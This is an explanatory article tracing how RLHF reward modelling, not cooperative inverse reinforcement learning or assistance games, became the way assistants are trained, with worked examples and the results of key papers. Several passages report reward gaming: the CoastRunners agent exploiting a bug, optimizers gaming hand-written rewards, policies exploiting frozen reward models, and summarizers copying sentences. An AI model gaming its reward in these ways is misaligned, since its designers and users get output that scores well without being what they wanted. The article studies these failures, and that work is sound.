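# Why reward modeling and RLHF, not assistance games, became the way frontier AI models are trained

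## Rewards, policies and learning what a person wants

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Since about 2022 it has been the usual way to turn a language model, a neural network that predicts text, into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. The assistance game, a rival proposal that took its modern form in 2016, models a person and a machine as partners with a shared goal that only the person knows. Theorists and roboticists took it up, but the companies that build the largest language models adopted RLHF.

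Both ideas take their vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to get a high numerical score. A user might upload a document and type "fix my report" without saying whether she wants the typos corrected or the whole argument rebuilt.

### States, actions and hidden goals

The standard model of a problem like this is the Markov decision process (MDP). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by four things:

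- a set of states of the world;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after the agent takes an action in the present one;
- a reward function, which gives the expected immediate reward for taking an action in a state.

"Markov" means the present state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next. For the writing assistant, the state includes the document and the conversation so far, and an action is a reply or an edit.

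A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its next action. What makes one policy better than another is its expected return, the average over all the chance events of the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. (The same sum results if there is no discounting but the run ends with probability 1 − γ after each step.) In a short exchange about a report γ can be 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delivering the version the user wanted earns 10, delivering the other version earns 0, and each question she has to answer costs 1.

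If the assistant knew which version the user wanted, this would be a trivial MDP. Because it doesn't know, the right model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent cannot see the state directly. The agent instead receives observations, and an observation function gives the probability of each observation for each action and resulting state. Here the assistant can see the document but not what the user wants. We call this hidden part of the state θ, the reward parameters, because it determines which reward function is correct.

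An agent in a POMDP acts on a belief state, a probability distribution over the possible states, which it updates by Bayes' rule after each observation. Because θ doesn't change during the conversation, the agent only has to multiply the old probability of each θ by the probability of the observation under that θ, then rescale the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose the assistant thinks the user is equally likely to want a copy-edit or a rebuild, and the user adds that the report goes out at five o'clock. If 60% of people who want a copy-edit and 20% of people who want a rebuild would mention such a deadline, the probability that the user wants a copy-edit rises from 50% to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 75%.

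Starting a copy-edit now has an expected reward of 7.5, while asking first and then delivering the right version has a reward of 10 − 1 = 9. The best policy is therefore to ask until the assistant's belief in one of the two versions passes 90%, even though nothing in the set-up explicitly tells it to seek information. As Kaelbling and colleagues stress, a POMDP does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, so a question is one more action with its own effect on reward. They also warn against acting on the most probable state alone. An assistant that did so would start copy-editing at 75% and lose 1.5 points on average.

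Not seeing something is also evidence. "Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains" gives the example of a robot in a row of four squares, where the third from the left is a goal the robot can recognize. The robot is equally likely to start in any of the other three, and each move has a 90% chance of succeeding. After it tries to move east twice without seeing the goal, its belief that it is in the easternmost square has risen from 33% to about 74%. Similarly, if a user doesn't object to an edit, that is weak evidence that she likes it.

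### Why hand-written rewards fail

So far we have taken the rewards 10, 0 and −1 as given. In practice somebody has to supply the rewards, and nobody knows how to write a formula for them when the task is something like "be helpful".

If someone writes a reward for document editing by hand, each fix leaves another gap that an optimizer will find. If the reward takes off a point for every spelling mistake, an empty document gets a perfect score. If it also rewards keeping the length, the optimizer can replace the mistakes with correctly spelled padding. If it adds a readability formula, a legal report loses the long qualifications it needs. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites a well-known case from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an agent trained on the game's score never finished the course. Instead,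 it used a bug to collect a high score by crashing round in circles.

Specifying a reward is hard even for tasks much less vague than helpfulness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensors, and it is unclear what function of camera pixels and joint angles would mean "clean". *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng) describes a different problem with driving. A driver could list the things that matter, but would struggle to write down exactly how to trade them off. The report has both problems, since "clear" is hard to measure and it is hard to state how to trade clarity off against completeness.

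Written rules have a similar problem. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has written a constitution that sets out principles for the model's conduct. In presenting it, the company explains that specific rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated or when the model follows them too rigidly. It still keeps a few absolute rules for high-stakes cases, because rules are predictable and easy to test.

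### Inferring the reward from behaviour

If people cannot state the reward, a machine may be able to infer it from what they do. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Reinforcement learning looks for the best behaviour under a given reward function, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that the observed behaviour is the best available and looks for the reward function that would make it so. Abbeel and Ng then used IRL in an algorithm that learns a task from an expert's demonstrations, treating the expert as maximizing a weighted sum of known features.

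Armstrong and Mindermann give the usual reasons for learning a reward function instead of copying the expert's behaviour. A reward function is often a much shorter description of a task than the behaviour it produces. It can carry over to a new environment, and it lets the machine do better than the person it learned from. An assistant that had only copied one user's edits to one report would have little guidance for the next report.

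The obstacle, which Ng and Russell called degeneracy, was clear from the start, since many different reward functions fit any given behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates several causes. A constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, so it fits whatever the observer sees. Rescaling a reward doesn't change the behaviour. Two rewards that differ in substance can also make the same actions optimal in the one environment observed. More data of the same kind does not help, because Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the ambiguity remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

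Some of this is harmless. If the only use for the reward is to compute a good policy, then any reward with the same optimal policies as the true one will do, a point that *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes explicitly. Watching the same expert in enough different environments removes more of it. But both remedies suppose that the expert acts optimally, and people do not. Suppose the user has rewritten her introduction five times and never touched the results table. Two accounts fit:

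- She cares most about the introduction, and spends her time where she cares.
- She cares most about the table, and puts off the part she dreads.

The behaviour is identical, and the help she needs is not.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved this formally. They split a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into actions and includes the person's skill, habits and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can output the observed policy whatever reward it is given. Also, if p and R explain the behaviour, so do −R and a planner that treats any reward as p would treat its negative. A user who wants a good report and works sensibly towards it therefore acts exactly like one who wants a bad report but makes every decision as if they wanted a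 good one.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the second user. If simplicity means the length of the shortest program that describes the pair, the mirror image is longer by little more than two minus signs. Some absurd pairs are simpler than the sensible one, such as a person who wants nothing and has a fixed habit for every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of the argument is only semi-formal, since program length depends on the programming language. They still seem right to conclude that inferring a reward requires assumptions about how people's actions relate to their wants, which observation alone cannot supply. Anyone who learns a reward from people therefore has a human model, an account of how a person acts given what they want, whether or not they write it down.

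### The noisily rational human

The most common human model is that people tend to pick what is better for them and make mistakes at random, with fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it as

P(choose c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′))

where the sum runs over all the options c′ that the person had, r is the reward, and β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best option wins almost every time. Researchers call this noisy or Boltzmann rationality. A version of it underlies maximum causal entropy IRL, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe as the most popular form of IRL.

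Jeon and colleagues show that much human behaviour fits the formula when it is treated as a choice among the things the person could have done. A demonstration is a choice among all the demonstrations the person could have given. Switching a robot off is a choice between stopping it and letting it continue. By the same logic, a user who undoes an edit has chosen the old paragraph over the new one.

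The simplest case is a choice between two options, such as two drafts of the same report. Set β = 1 and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r₁):

P(draft 1 over draft 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to turn pairwise comparisons into scores. If draft 1 is better by 1 unit of reward, the probability that it is preferred is 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 1/1.368, or about 0.73. A gap of 0 gives 0.5 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Christiano and colleagues used this formula to fit rewards to human comparisons. They liken it to Elo chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

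The predictions depend only on the difference between two drafts' rewards, so adding 100 to every draft's reward doesn't change them. The user's choices don't determine β either, because a careful user with mild preferences can choose each draft the same percentage of the time as a careless user with strong ones. In practice, researchers fix β, and the scale of the rewards then reflects both how careful the user is and how strong their preferences are.

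The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer θ from a person's choices. For example, a light edit might be worth 1 and a rebuild 0 to a user who wants copy-editing, and the reverse to a user who wants a rebuild. If both kinds of user are equally likely at first, one choice of the lightly edited draft raises the probability that the user wants copy-editing to 73%, and three such choices in a row raise it to 95%. Doing this properly requires keeping a probability for every possible reward function, which Jeon and colleagues note is often intractable. Much practical work, including Christiano's method, which they give as an example, keeps only the single reward function that best fits the choices.

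But human error can also be systematic. Someone who always picks the longer draft because it looks more thorough makes the same mistake each time, and under the formula, three such mistakes produce 95% confidence in the wrong answer. Christiano and colleagues addressed a different flaw by assuming that 10% of responses are random, because raters sometimes slip even when the answer is obvious. This assumption lowers the 0.73 above to 0.71 and caps every prediction at 95%, but it does not correct a consistent bias.

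### What a language model learns first

Pretraining teaches a language model to write, so neither RLHF nor an assistance game has to. Developers take a very large body of text, cut it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust the network to predict each token from the ones before it. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent model pretrained on about 12 trillion tokens. Pretraining gives the network grammar, facts and some ability to reason, but no particular tendency to help. Given the words "fix my report", a pretrained model may well continue with "by Friday" rather than offer help, since that is a plausible way for the text to go on.

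Supervised fine-tuning trains the model in the same way as pretraining, but on example conversations in which an assistant replies well. The one technical difference, according to *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), is that the training error counts only the assistant's replies, so the model learns to write them and not to predict what users say. Fine-tuning uses much less data than pretraining. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) gives 0.6 billion tokens against 4 trillion as an illustration. For the Olmo 3 family of open models, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 45 billion tokens for everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, against 5.93 trillion in the main pretraining stage. Developers normally include fine-tuning, although *Represented but misread* (2026) describes a line of Olmo 3 models that goes directly from pretraining to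 reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning is imitation and uses no reward function. It requires a person or another model to write the good reply first, but many people who could not rewrite a muddled report can still tell which of two rewrites is better.

RLHF collects such comparisons, fits a reward function to them, and then trains a policy to score well on that function. Assistance-game training produces a single policy without a separate stage for fitting a reward function. It treats θ as part of the hidden state, so finding out what the user wants, by watching or asking her, is part of acting well.

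## Assistance games, 2007 to 2016

Programs that help a person with a task by modelling it as a POMDP are older than the term "assistance game". *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia* (2005) describes a system that prompts people through washing their hands. Its designers knew the user's goal, and the uncertainty was about her progress. In 2007, a group at Oregon State University studied the opposite case, in which the assistant can observe the state of the task but not the user's goal.

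### Inferring a goal by watching

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2007) describes a user who starts with one goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the user does. It can act between her moves or do nothing, and it tries to minimize the average total cost of reaching the goal.

To turn this into a POMDP, Fern and colleagues assumed that the user follows a fixed policy π(a | s, g), the probability that she takes action a in state s when her goal is g. Her moves are then part of how the world responds to the assistant, and her goal is the only part of the state that the assistant cannot see. They called this an assistant POMDP, though it is now usually called an assistance POMDP. After each of her moves, the assistant uses π to update its belief about her goal by Bayes' rule. Fern and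 colleagues started with the noisily rational formula for π and corrected it as they watched each user.

Exact solutions were feasible only for the simplest tasks, so Fern and colleagues used a shortcut. For each possible goal, the assistant calculates how valuable each action would be if it knew that goal for certain. It then averages these values, weighted by the current probability of each goal, and picks the action with the highest average. This amounts to assuming that the assistant will know the goal after one more step, so it never gives up any value to learn more. For example, if the writing assistant is 75% sure the user wants a copy-edit and waiting has no penalty, the shortcut values waiting at 10 and asking at 9, so the assistant never asks. Fern and colleagues argued that this would seldom matter, because people working towards a goal soon reveal it. Their experiments did not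 include questions from the assistant.

The fullest results are in a journal article with the same title, *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014). Twelve computer science graduate students played two simple games with the assistant's help. In one, they crossed a grid of 49 cells to fetch something, and had to open a door before every move unless the assistant had already opened the right one. The assistant cut the number of user actions by a little over half, compared with the fewest needed without help. Opening doors at random would have cut it by 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have cut it by 78%. In the other, a kitchen game with eight recipes, two versions of the shortcut cut user actions by 54% and 64%. A 2006 version of the study, with seven recipes, found a reduction of only about 40%, which Fern and colleagues attributed largely to recipes that shared ingredients.

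The third test simulated a user making 810 recorded requests to open or save a file in a hierarchy of 226 folders. The assistant suggested three folders and revised its suggestions if the user ignored them. The user needed an average of 1.23 clicks, compared with 1.37 with an existing predictor and 2.6 with the Windows default.

These are good results for such a crude method, but the experimenters made the problem easier by telling each student which goal to pursue. In informal trials, people who chose their own goals had changed them halfway through, and the model assumes that the goal stays the same throughout a task.

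Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, renamed the problem a hidden-goal MDP and explained why a short-sighted assistant can do so well. They considered tasks where the assistant offers a next step, which the user takes if it suits her goal and otherwise ignores without penalty. Suppose the assistant always offers the step most likely to suit her goal, given the goals still possible. If she does something else, the goals that the offered step suited are ruled out. The step she took was no more likely to suit her goal than the offered one, so the remaining goals hold at most half of the previous probability. With 226 equally likely goals, the assistant can therefore make at most seven wrong offers, because eight would leave at most 1/256 of the original probability, less than the true goal's 1/226.

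Throughout this work, the user is unaware of the assistant and acts as she would alone. The assistant infers what it can from her behavior.

### The 2016 definition

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues including Stuart Russell, made the human a player in the problem. The paper starts from two faults in using IRL to get machines to do what people want. The first is easy to fix. A robot that watches someone make her morning coffee and adopts her reward function will want coffee itself, when it should want her to have coffee. The second is that IRL assumes the person is doing the task as efficiently as she can. Someone who wants a robot to learn to make coffee would do better to explain the steps and show it where she keeps the spare beans, and the robot might ask what a button is for. IRL can't account for this teaching and questioning,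 because neither is an efficient way to make coffee.

Their alternative is a game with two players, a human H and a robot R. A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game consists of:

- a set S of world states, which both players can see;
- a set of actions for the human, Aᴴ, and another for the robot, Aᴿ;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), which gives the probability of the next state after both have acted;
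- a set Θ of possible reward parameters θ;
- a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which is the same for both players;
- a distribution P₀(s₀, θ) over the starting state and the reward parameters, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ.

At the start, chance draws s₀ and θ from P₀, and only the human learns θ. At each step both players see the state, choose their actions, see what the other did and receive the same reward. The robot's policy can depend on all the states and actions so far, but not on θ or on the rewards themselves, which would give θ away. The human's policy can depend on θ as well. The best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected joint return,

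E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ]

where the average runs over θ as well as over everything else that is left to chance.

In the writing example, θ is whether the user wants a copy-edit or a rebuild, her actions are what she types, and the assistant's actions are its replies and edits. When the assistant had to take her request as given and was 75% sure what she wanted, its best option was to ask, for a return of 9. In the game, she also chooses what to type. If adding "just the typos" to her request reduces the reward by 0.2 and the assistant understands it, their shared return is 9.8. The shared reward gives her a reason to be clear and the assistant a reason to pay attention, although the designer rewards neither directly.

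Games of this kind are now usually called assistance games. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the paper's first author, prefers to use that term for a wider class that includes games with several people or changing preferences. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, he described CIRL as the simplest base case.

### From two players to one

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that finding the best pair of policies in a CIRL game reduces to solving a POMDP with a single decision-maker. The problem looks much harder than that because two players with different information have to coordinate their actions.

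The reduction uses a hypothetical coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ. The human takes the action that the rule assigns to her θ. Because the coordinator knows the rule, the human's action reveals which values of θ are still possible. For any pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same return. The reduced problem has only |S| × |Θ| hidden states, because θ is the only private information and it never changes.

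Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. The robot can discard the rest of the history, as in an ordinary POMDP.

The paper acknowledges two limits of the reduction. First, the coordinator has to choose among whole rules, and with three human actions and ten values of θ, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules for a single step. Second, a coordinator could exist only if the human and the robot agreed on their policies before the human learned θ, and nobody can program a person to follow her half of the plan. The optimal pair of policies is therefore an upper bound on what the two could achieve. How a real person and a machine would arrive at matching policies remained an open question.

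### The paperclip game

The second result concerns a person who acts as if she were alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved it with a small game that Russell retells in *Human Compatible* (2019). A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot sees what she made, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each, and the game ends.

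The robot has no further chance to learn, so its best choice depends only on the average of θ under its belief. If that average is m, the three options are worth 90m, 50 and 90(1 − m). It should make 50 of each item when m is between 4/9 and 5/9, and 90 of the more valuable item otherwise.

Suppose first that the human ignores the robot. Two paperclips earn her 2θ, two staples earn 2(1 − θ), and one of each earns θ + (1 − θ) = 1. Two paperclips are best if θ is above 0.5, and two staples are best if it is below. One of each ties with them only when θ is exactly 0.5, so in practice she sends one of two signals. After two paperclips, the robot infers that θ is above 0.5, with an average of 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips. Either way, the pair earns 92 times the value of the better item, which averages 92 × 0.75 = 69.0.

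The robot never learns when she is nearly indifferent, in which case its best response would be to make 50 of each. She could signal this by making one of each, an option she has not been using. If she does so when θ is near one half, the totals are as follows.

| Human makes | Robot makes | Joint reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 1 + 50 = 51 |
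| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

She should switch from two staples to one of each where the first two totals are equal:

92(1 − θ) = 51, so θ = 41/92 ≈ 0.446

By symmetry, she should switch to two paperclips at θ = 51/92 ≈ 0.554. The robot's replies are still right under these cut-offs. For example, after one of each, θ averages 0.5, so 50 of each is worth 50, while 90 of either item is worth 45.

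At θ = 0.49, making one of each lowers the human's reward from her own move by 0.02 but raises the joint total from 46.92 to 51. At θ = 0.5, it doesn't lower her own reward at all, and the pair earns 51 instead of 46. This works even if the robot assumes she is acting alone, because it will infer from one of each that θ is exactly 0.5 and make 50 of each. Her best response to such a robot is therefore not to act as if she were alone, and the theorem is that games with this property exist. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that teach well over those that earn the most.

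However, the expected total rises only from 69.0 to about 69.3, because she uses the middle signal in just 10/92 (about 11%) of cases, and it adds 2.5 on average when she does. Even if the robot could read θ directly, the average would still be about 69.3, since 90 of the more valuable item is usually the best choice and two signals are enough to identify that item. The game proves that it can be suboptimal for the human to act as if alone, but it gives no evidence of how much people generally lose by doing so. Hadfield-Menell (2021) argues in his doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, that solutions in which the human teaches can be substantially more efficient than methods based on imitation.

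### Teaching a robot on a grid

For the paperclip game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could compute the solution exhaustively. For anything larger they needed an approximation, and they derived one for the case where the robot uses IRL and the reward is a weighted sum of features, with θ as the weights. A robot of this kind looks for a θ that would lead a typical person to encounter the features in the amounts it observed. A good teacher should therefore choose a demonstration that produces the right amounts. The rule is to choose the path τ that maximizes

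φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the total of each feature along the path τ, and φ_θ is the total the robot would expect from someone whose weights are θ. The first term is the reward the human earns during the demonstration. The second penalizes paths that would mislead the robot, and η sets the weight of this penalty. When η = 0, the rule gives the ordinary expert demonstration.

They tested the rule on a grid where some areas are worth more than others. The human steers the robot for the first half of each run, then the robot starts from a random square and acts on what it has learned for the second half. In one example with two valuable areas, the teaching demonstration visits both. The expert demonstration goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns little except where the maximum is.

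The full experiment compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly drawn sets of weights, with either 3 or 10 features. The main measure was regret, the reward the robot loses by acting on its estimate of θ instead of the true value. Two other measures compared the estimated reward function, and the behaviour it would produce, with the true ones. Teaching beat expert demonstration on all three (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 in each case). The F statistic compares the effect with the noise in the data, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a large F does not by itself mean a large saving in reward. On the two other measures, teaching had a greater advantage with 3 features than with 10, which the paper interprets as a sign that fewer features make the teaching problem easier.

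A follow-up varied how rational the robot assumed the human was. The robot learned nothing from her path if it assumed she moved at random. If it assumed she was perfectly optimal, many values of θ predicted the same path, so she could not tell it which was hers. Regret was lowest when the assumed rationality was between these extremes.

In both experiments, the "human" was a program that knew θ exactly and knew how the robot would learn from its observations. The results show how much a perfectly informed teacher can help, but not whether an ordinary user would teach this way or correctly guess how the machine interprets her.

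### Hopes and solved cases

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hoped for much more than better demonstrations. In their account, the shared reward would lead the human to teach, the robot to learn actively and the two to communicate, without anyone programming these behaviors separately. They wanted machines that start with no fixed purpose and "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that a machine's uncertainty about human objectives is crucial to making AI provably beneficial at any level of intelligence. Hadfield-Menell's group soon used an assistance game to study when a robot would let a person switch it off.

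The problems solved by 2016 were much smaller. The paperclip game has one unknown number and one move for each player. The grid experiment had at most ten unknown weights, and its robot learned from a single path. Fern and colleagues had handled more goals, up to 226 folders, but only with a shortcut that rules out asking questions to gain information. None of these systems had to understand a sentence. In the paperclip game and the grid experiment, the robot only watches while the human demonstrates, so these examples include teaching but no active learning. The robot that asks about the button on the coffee machine appears in the paper's introduction but not in its experiments.

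Hadfield-Menell was cautious about building such systems. He told Filan in 2021 that assistance games were primarily an analytical tool for stating assumptions about a person and a machine and working out what follows from them. He thought near-term systems could benefit from tracking their uncertainty about what people want. But he said existing inference methods could not track the kind of uncertainty needed for systems advanced enough to be dangerous.

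## The reward-model pipeline, 2017 to 2022

While Hadfield-Menell's group was solving small games, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were trying to train large neural networks from human feedback. Such networks needed hundreds or thousands of hours of play to learn Atari games, more than anyone could watch and score. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues proposed training a second network to predict a person's judgements and using its predictions as the reward.

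### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Their method keeps two networks, a policy and a reward model, and hides the game's own score from both. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the game or simulator, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the total reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system cuts pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, from this behaviour. A person picks the better clip, calls them equal, or says she can't tell.
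3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the comparisons collected so far.

The third process uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with the total reward over a clip in place of the reward of a draft. Suppose the reward model scores clip A 1 unit higher than clip B. It then predicts a 73% chance that the person will prefer A (ignoring the allowance for random slips). The training error is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to her choice, which is 0.31 if she picks A and 1.31 if she picks B. In the second case, training shrinks or reverses the gap between the two scores.

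Training a reward model on human comparisons takes very little human attention. In the Atari experiments, people compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, covering 275,000 steps, or about 0.55% of the 50 million steps in a training run. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing for one run about $25, so cheaper labels would no longer have saved much.

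On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The policy never got past the first level of Q\*bert, where short clips are confusing to judge. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than the same kind of algorithm trained on the real score, because raters gave credit for any progress towards overtaking a car. The human-feedback results come from a single run per task, so small differences mean little.

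In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons, which one of the researchers made in less than an hour. The task had no true reward to compare the result with. Writing a reward function for a backflip by hand would be hard, and demonstrating the backflip by controlling the robot's joints would be harder.

The policy and the reward model were separate networks from the start, but they were trained together. The system collected a first batch of comparisons from an untrained policy, then collected more at a decreasing rate as the policy improved. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the comparisons at the beginning, the results were poor. On Pong, a policy trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally indefinitely. The reward model had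 been trained only on bad play, so it had learned only part of what mattered. They concluded that human feedback generally has to continue throughout reinforcement learning.

The system used a crude method to choose its questions. It trained three copies of the reward model and asked about the pairs on which they disagreed most, although on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues wrote that it would ideally ask the question with the highest expected value of information, which is how the best policy in an assistance game chooses its questions. They also described their method as a possible instance of CIRL in which the human can only state preferences.

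### Separating what from how

A year later, DeepMind's *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) made the general case for this design. It proposed splitting the problem in two, with a reward model learning what to achieve and a policy learning how to achieve it.

The proposal assumes that a machine can learn people's intentions accurately enough from data and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. If both assumptions hold, separating the reward model from the policy has several practical advantages. The user doesn't have to give feedback on everything the policy does. She judges only the outcome, and the reinforcement-learning algorithm works out which earlier actions led to it. Developers can replace the algorithm with a better one and keep the reward model. When the system misbehaves, they can check whether the reward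 model gave a bad answer a high score or the policy failed to find good answers.

Leike and colleagues illustrated how to check a reward model with nine Atari games, plotting the learned reward against the true score. The two matched well in games such as Beam Rider and Q\*bert and badly in others such as Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. Outside games there is no true score. Developers can still test a reward model on comparisons left out of its training, but this only shows whether it agrees with the raters on responses like the ones they rated.

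Leike and colleagues also considered CIRL and thought its optimal solution unrealistic because, as its inventors had acknowledged, nobody can make the user follow her half of the plan. They added that if the user could observe her own reward function, as the definition requires, she could simply give it to the machine. This is a fair objection to the formal solution but a weaker one to the general idea. The user in the writing example knows that she wants a copy-edit and can say so, but she could not write down a function that scores copy-edits. Leike and colleagues kept CIRL's ideas that the machine should optimize a reward it cannot see directly and that finding efficient ways for people to communicate their intentions is a central problem.

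Their design, like the 2017 one, still trained the reward model and the policy concurrently. Earlier experiments had shown that a policy learns to exploit a reward model that has stopped learning, and Leike and colleagues called such exploitation possibly the greatest weakness of the approach.

### The move to language

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). They trained it to continue book passages in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts.

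Hired raters saw four outputs at a time and picked the best. In an earlier version, raters scored outputs from 1 to 10, but good raters used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the model changed.

For style, 5,000 of these choices were enough. Raters preferred the trained model's continuation to the original model's in 88% of cases for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Training for summaries took 60,000 choices. Raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts, but the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Raters rewarded this, though it was not quite what the researchers wanted. The instructions told raters to penalize inaccuracy and did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is easy to check. Raters liked a baseline that just copied the first three sentences even more than the model's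 summaries.

Ziegler and colleagues compared online and offline label collection. In the online version, they collected labels throughout training and retrained the reward model 19 times after the initial fit. In the offline version, all the labels came from the original model's outputs. The two did equally well on style. On summaries, raters preferred the online version for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, according to the results table (the introduction gives 71% for Reddit). But in the same table, raters preferred a model trained on 30,000 labels to one trained on 60,000 for Reddit summaries, so differences between training runs could account for some of the online advantage.

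Online collection was also difficult to run. A bug in the labelling, the reward model or the policy training would stop all three, and each part was hard to debug while the others kept changing. By the time quality checks caught a careless rater, the reward model might already have learned from that rater's answers. Ziegler and colleagues therefore planned to work in batches. They would collect labels, train the reward model, freeze it, train the policy against it, and then collect labels on the new policy's outputs. The separate reward-modelling phase comes from this plan, which they adopted for reasons of engineering and data quality. They still thought fully offline collection was worse.

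They also tried to merge the two networks into one with two outputs, which might have helped the reward model keep up with the policy. This didn't work because they had at most 60,000 labelled examples for the reward but 2 million episodes for the policy. To stay accurate on the reward, the network had to train on the same labels many times, and it overfitted to them. The method still differed considerably from assistance-game training, since the shared network learned its reward output from separate labels.

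In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) carried out the plan to collect comparisons in batches, alternating between sending large sets to raters and retraining on everything collected so far. The final dataset had 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries. The slower pace gave the researchers time to train the raters, answer their questions in a shared chat room and monitor their work. The raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

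This time the summaries were good. Stiennon and colleagues used models in the style of GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2. Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Part of the advantage came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries, but after correcting for length, raters still preferred those from the larger, 6.7-billion-parameter version about 65% of the time. That model also summarized news articles well, although it was trained only on Reddit.

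Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that comparing their model with one trained by imitation isn't quite fair. Raters spent thousands of hours choosing between summaries, and the researchers could not afford to spend as much on collecting excellent summaries for the other model to imitate. Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to running one specialized machine-learning processor for 320 days.

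### The objective

Both language projects trained the policy π to maximize the same quantity, which became the standard RLHF objective:

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

The terms are as follows.

- x is a prompt from a dataset. For an assistant, it includes the conversation so far.
- y is a complete response that the policy writes to x, and E is the average over prompts and responses.
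- r(x, y) is the score that the reward model gives the response.
- π(y | x) is the probability that the policy writes y, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a fixed reference model would write it. The reference model is usually the model from which reinforcement learning started.
- β sets the price of moving away from the reference model. It has nothing to do with the β that measured a person's rationality.

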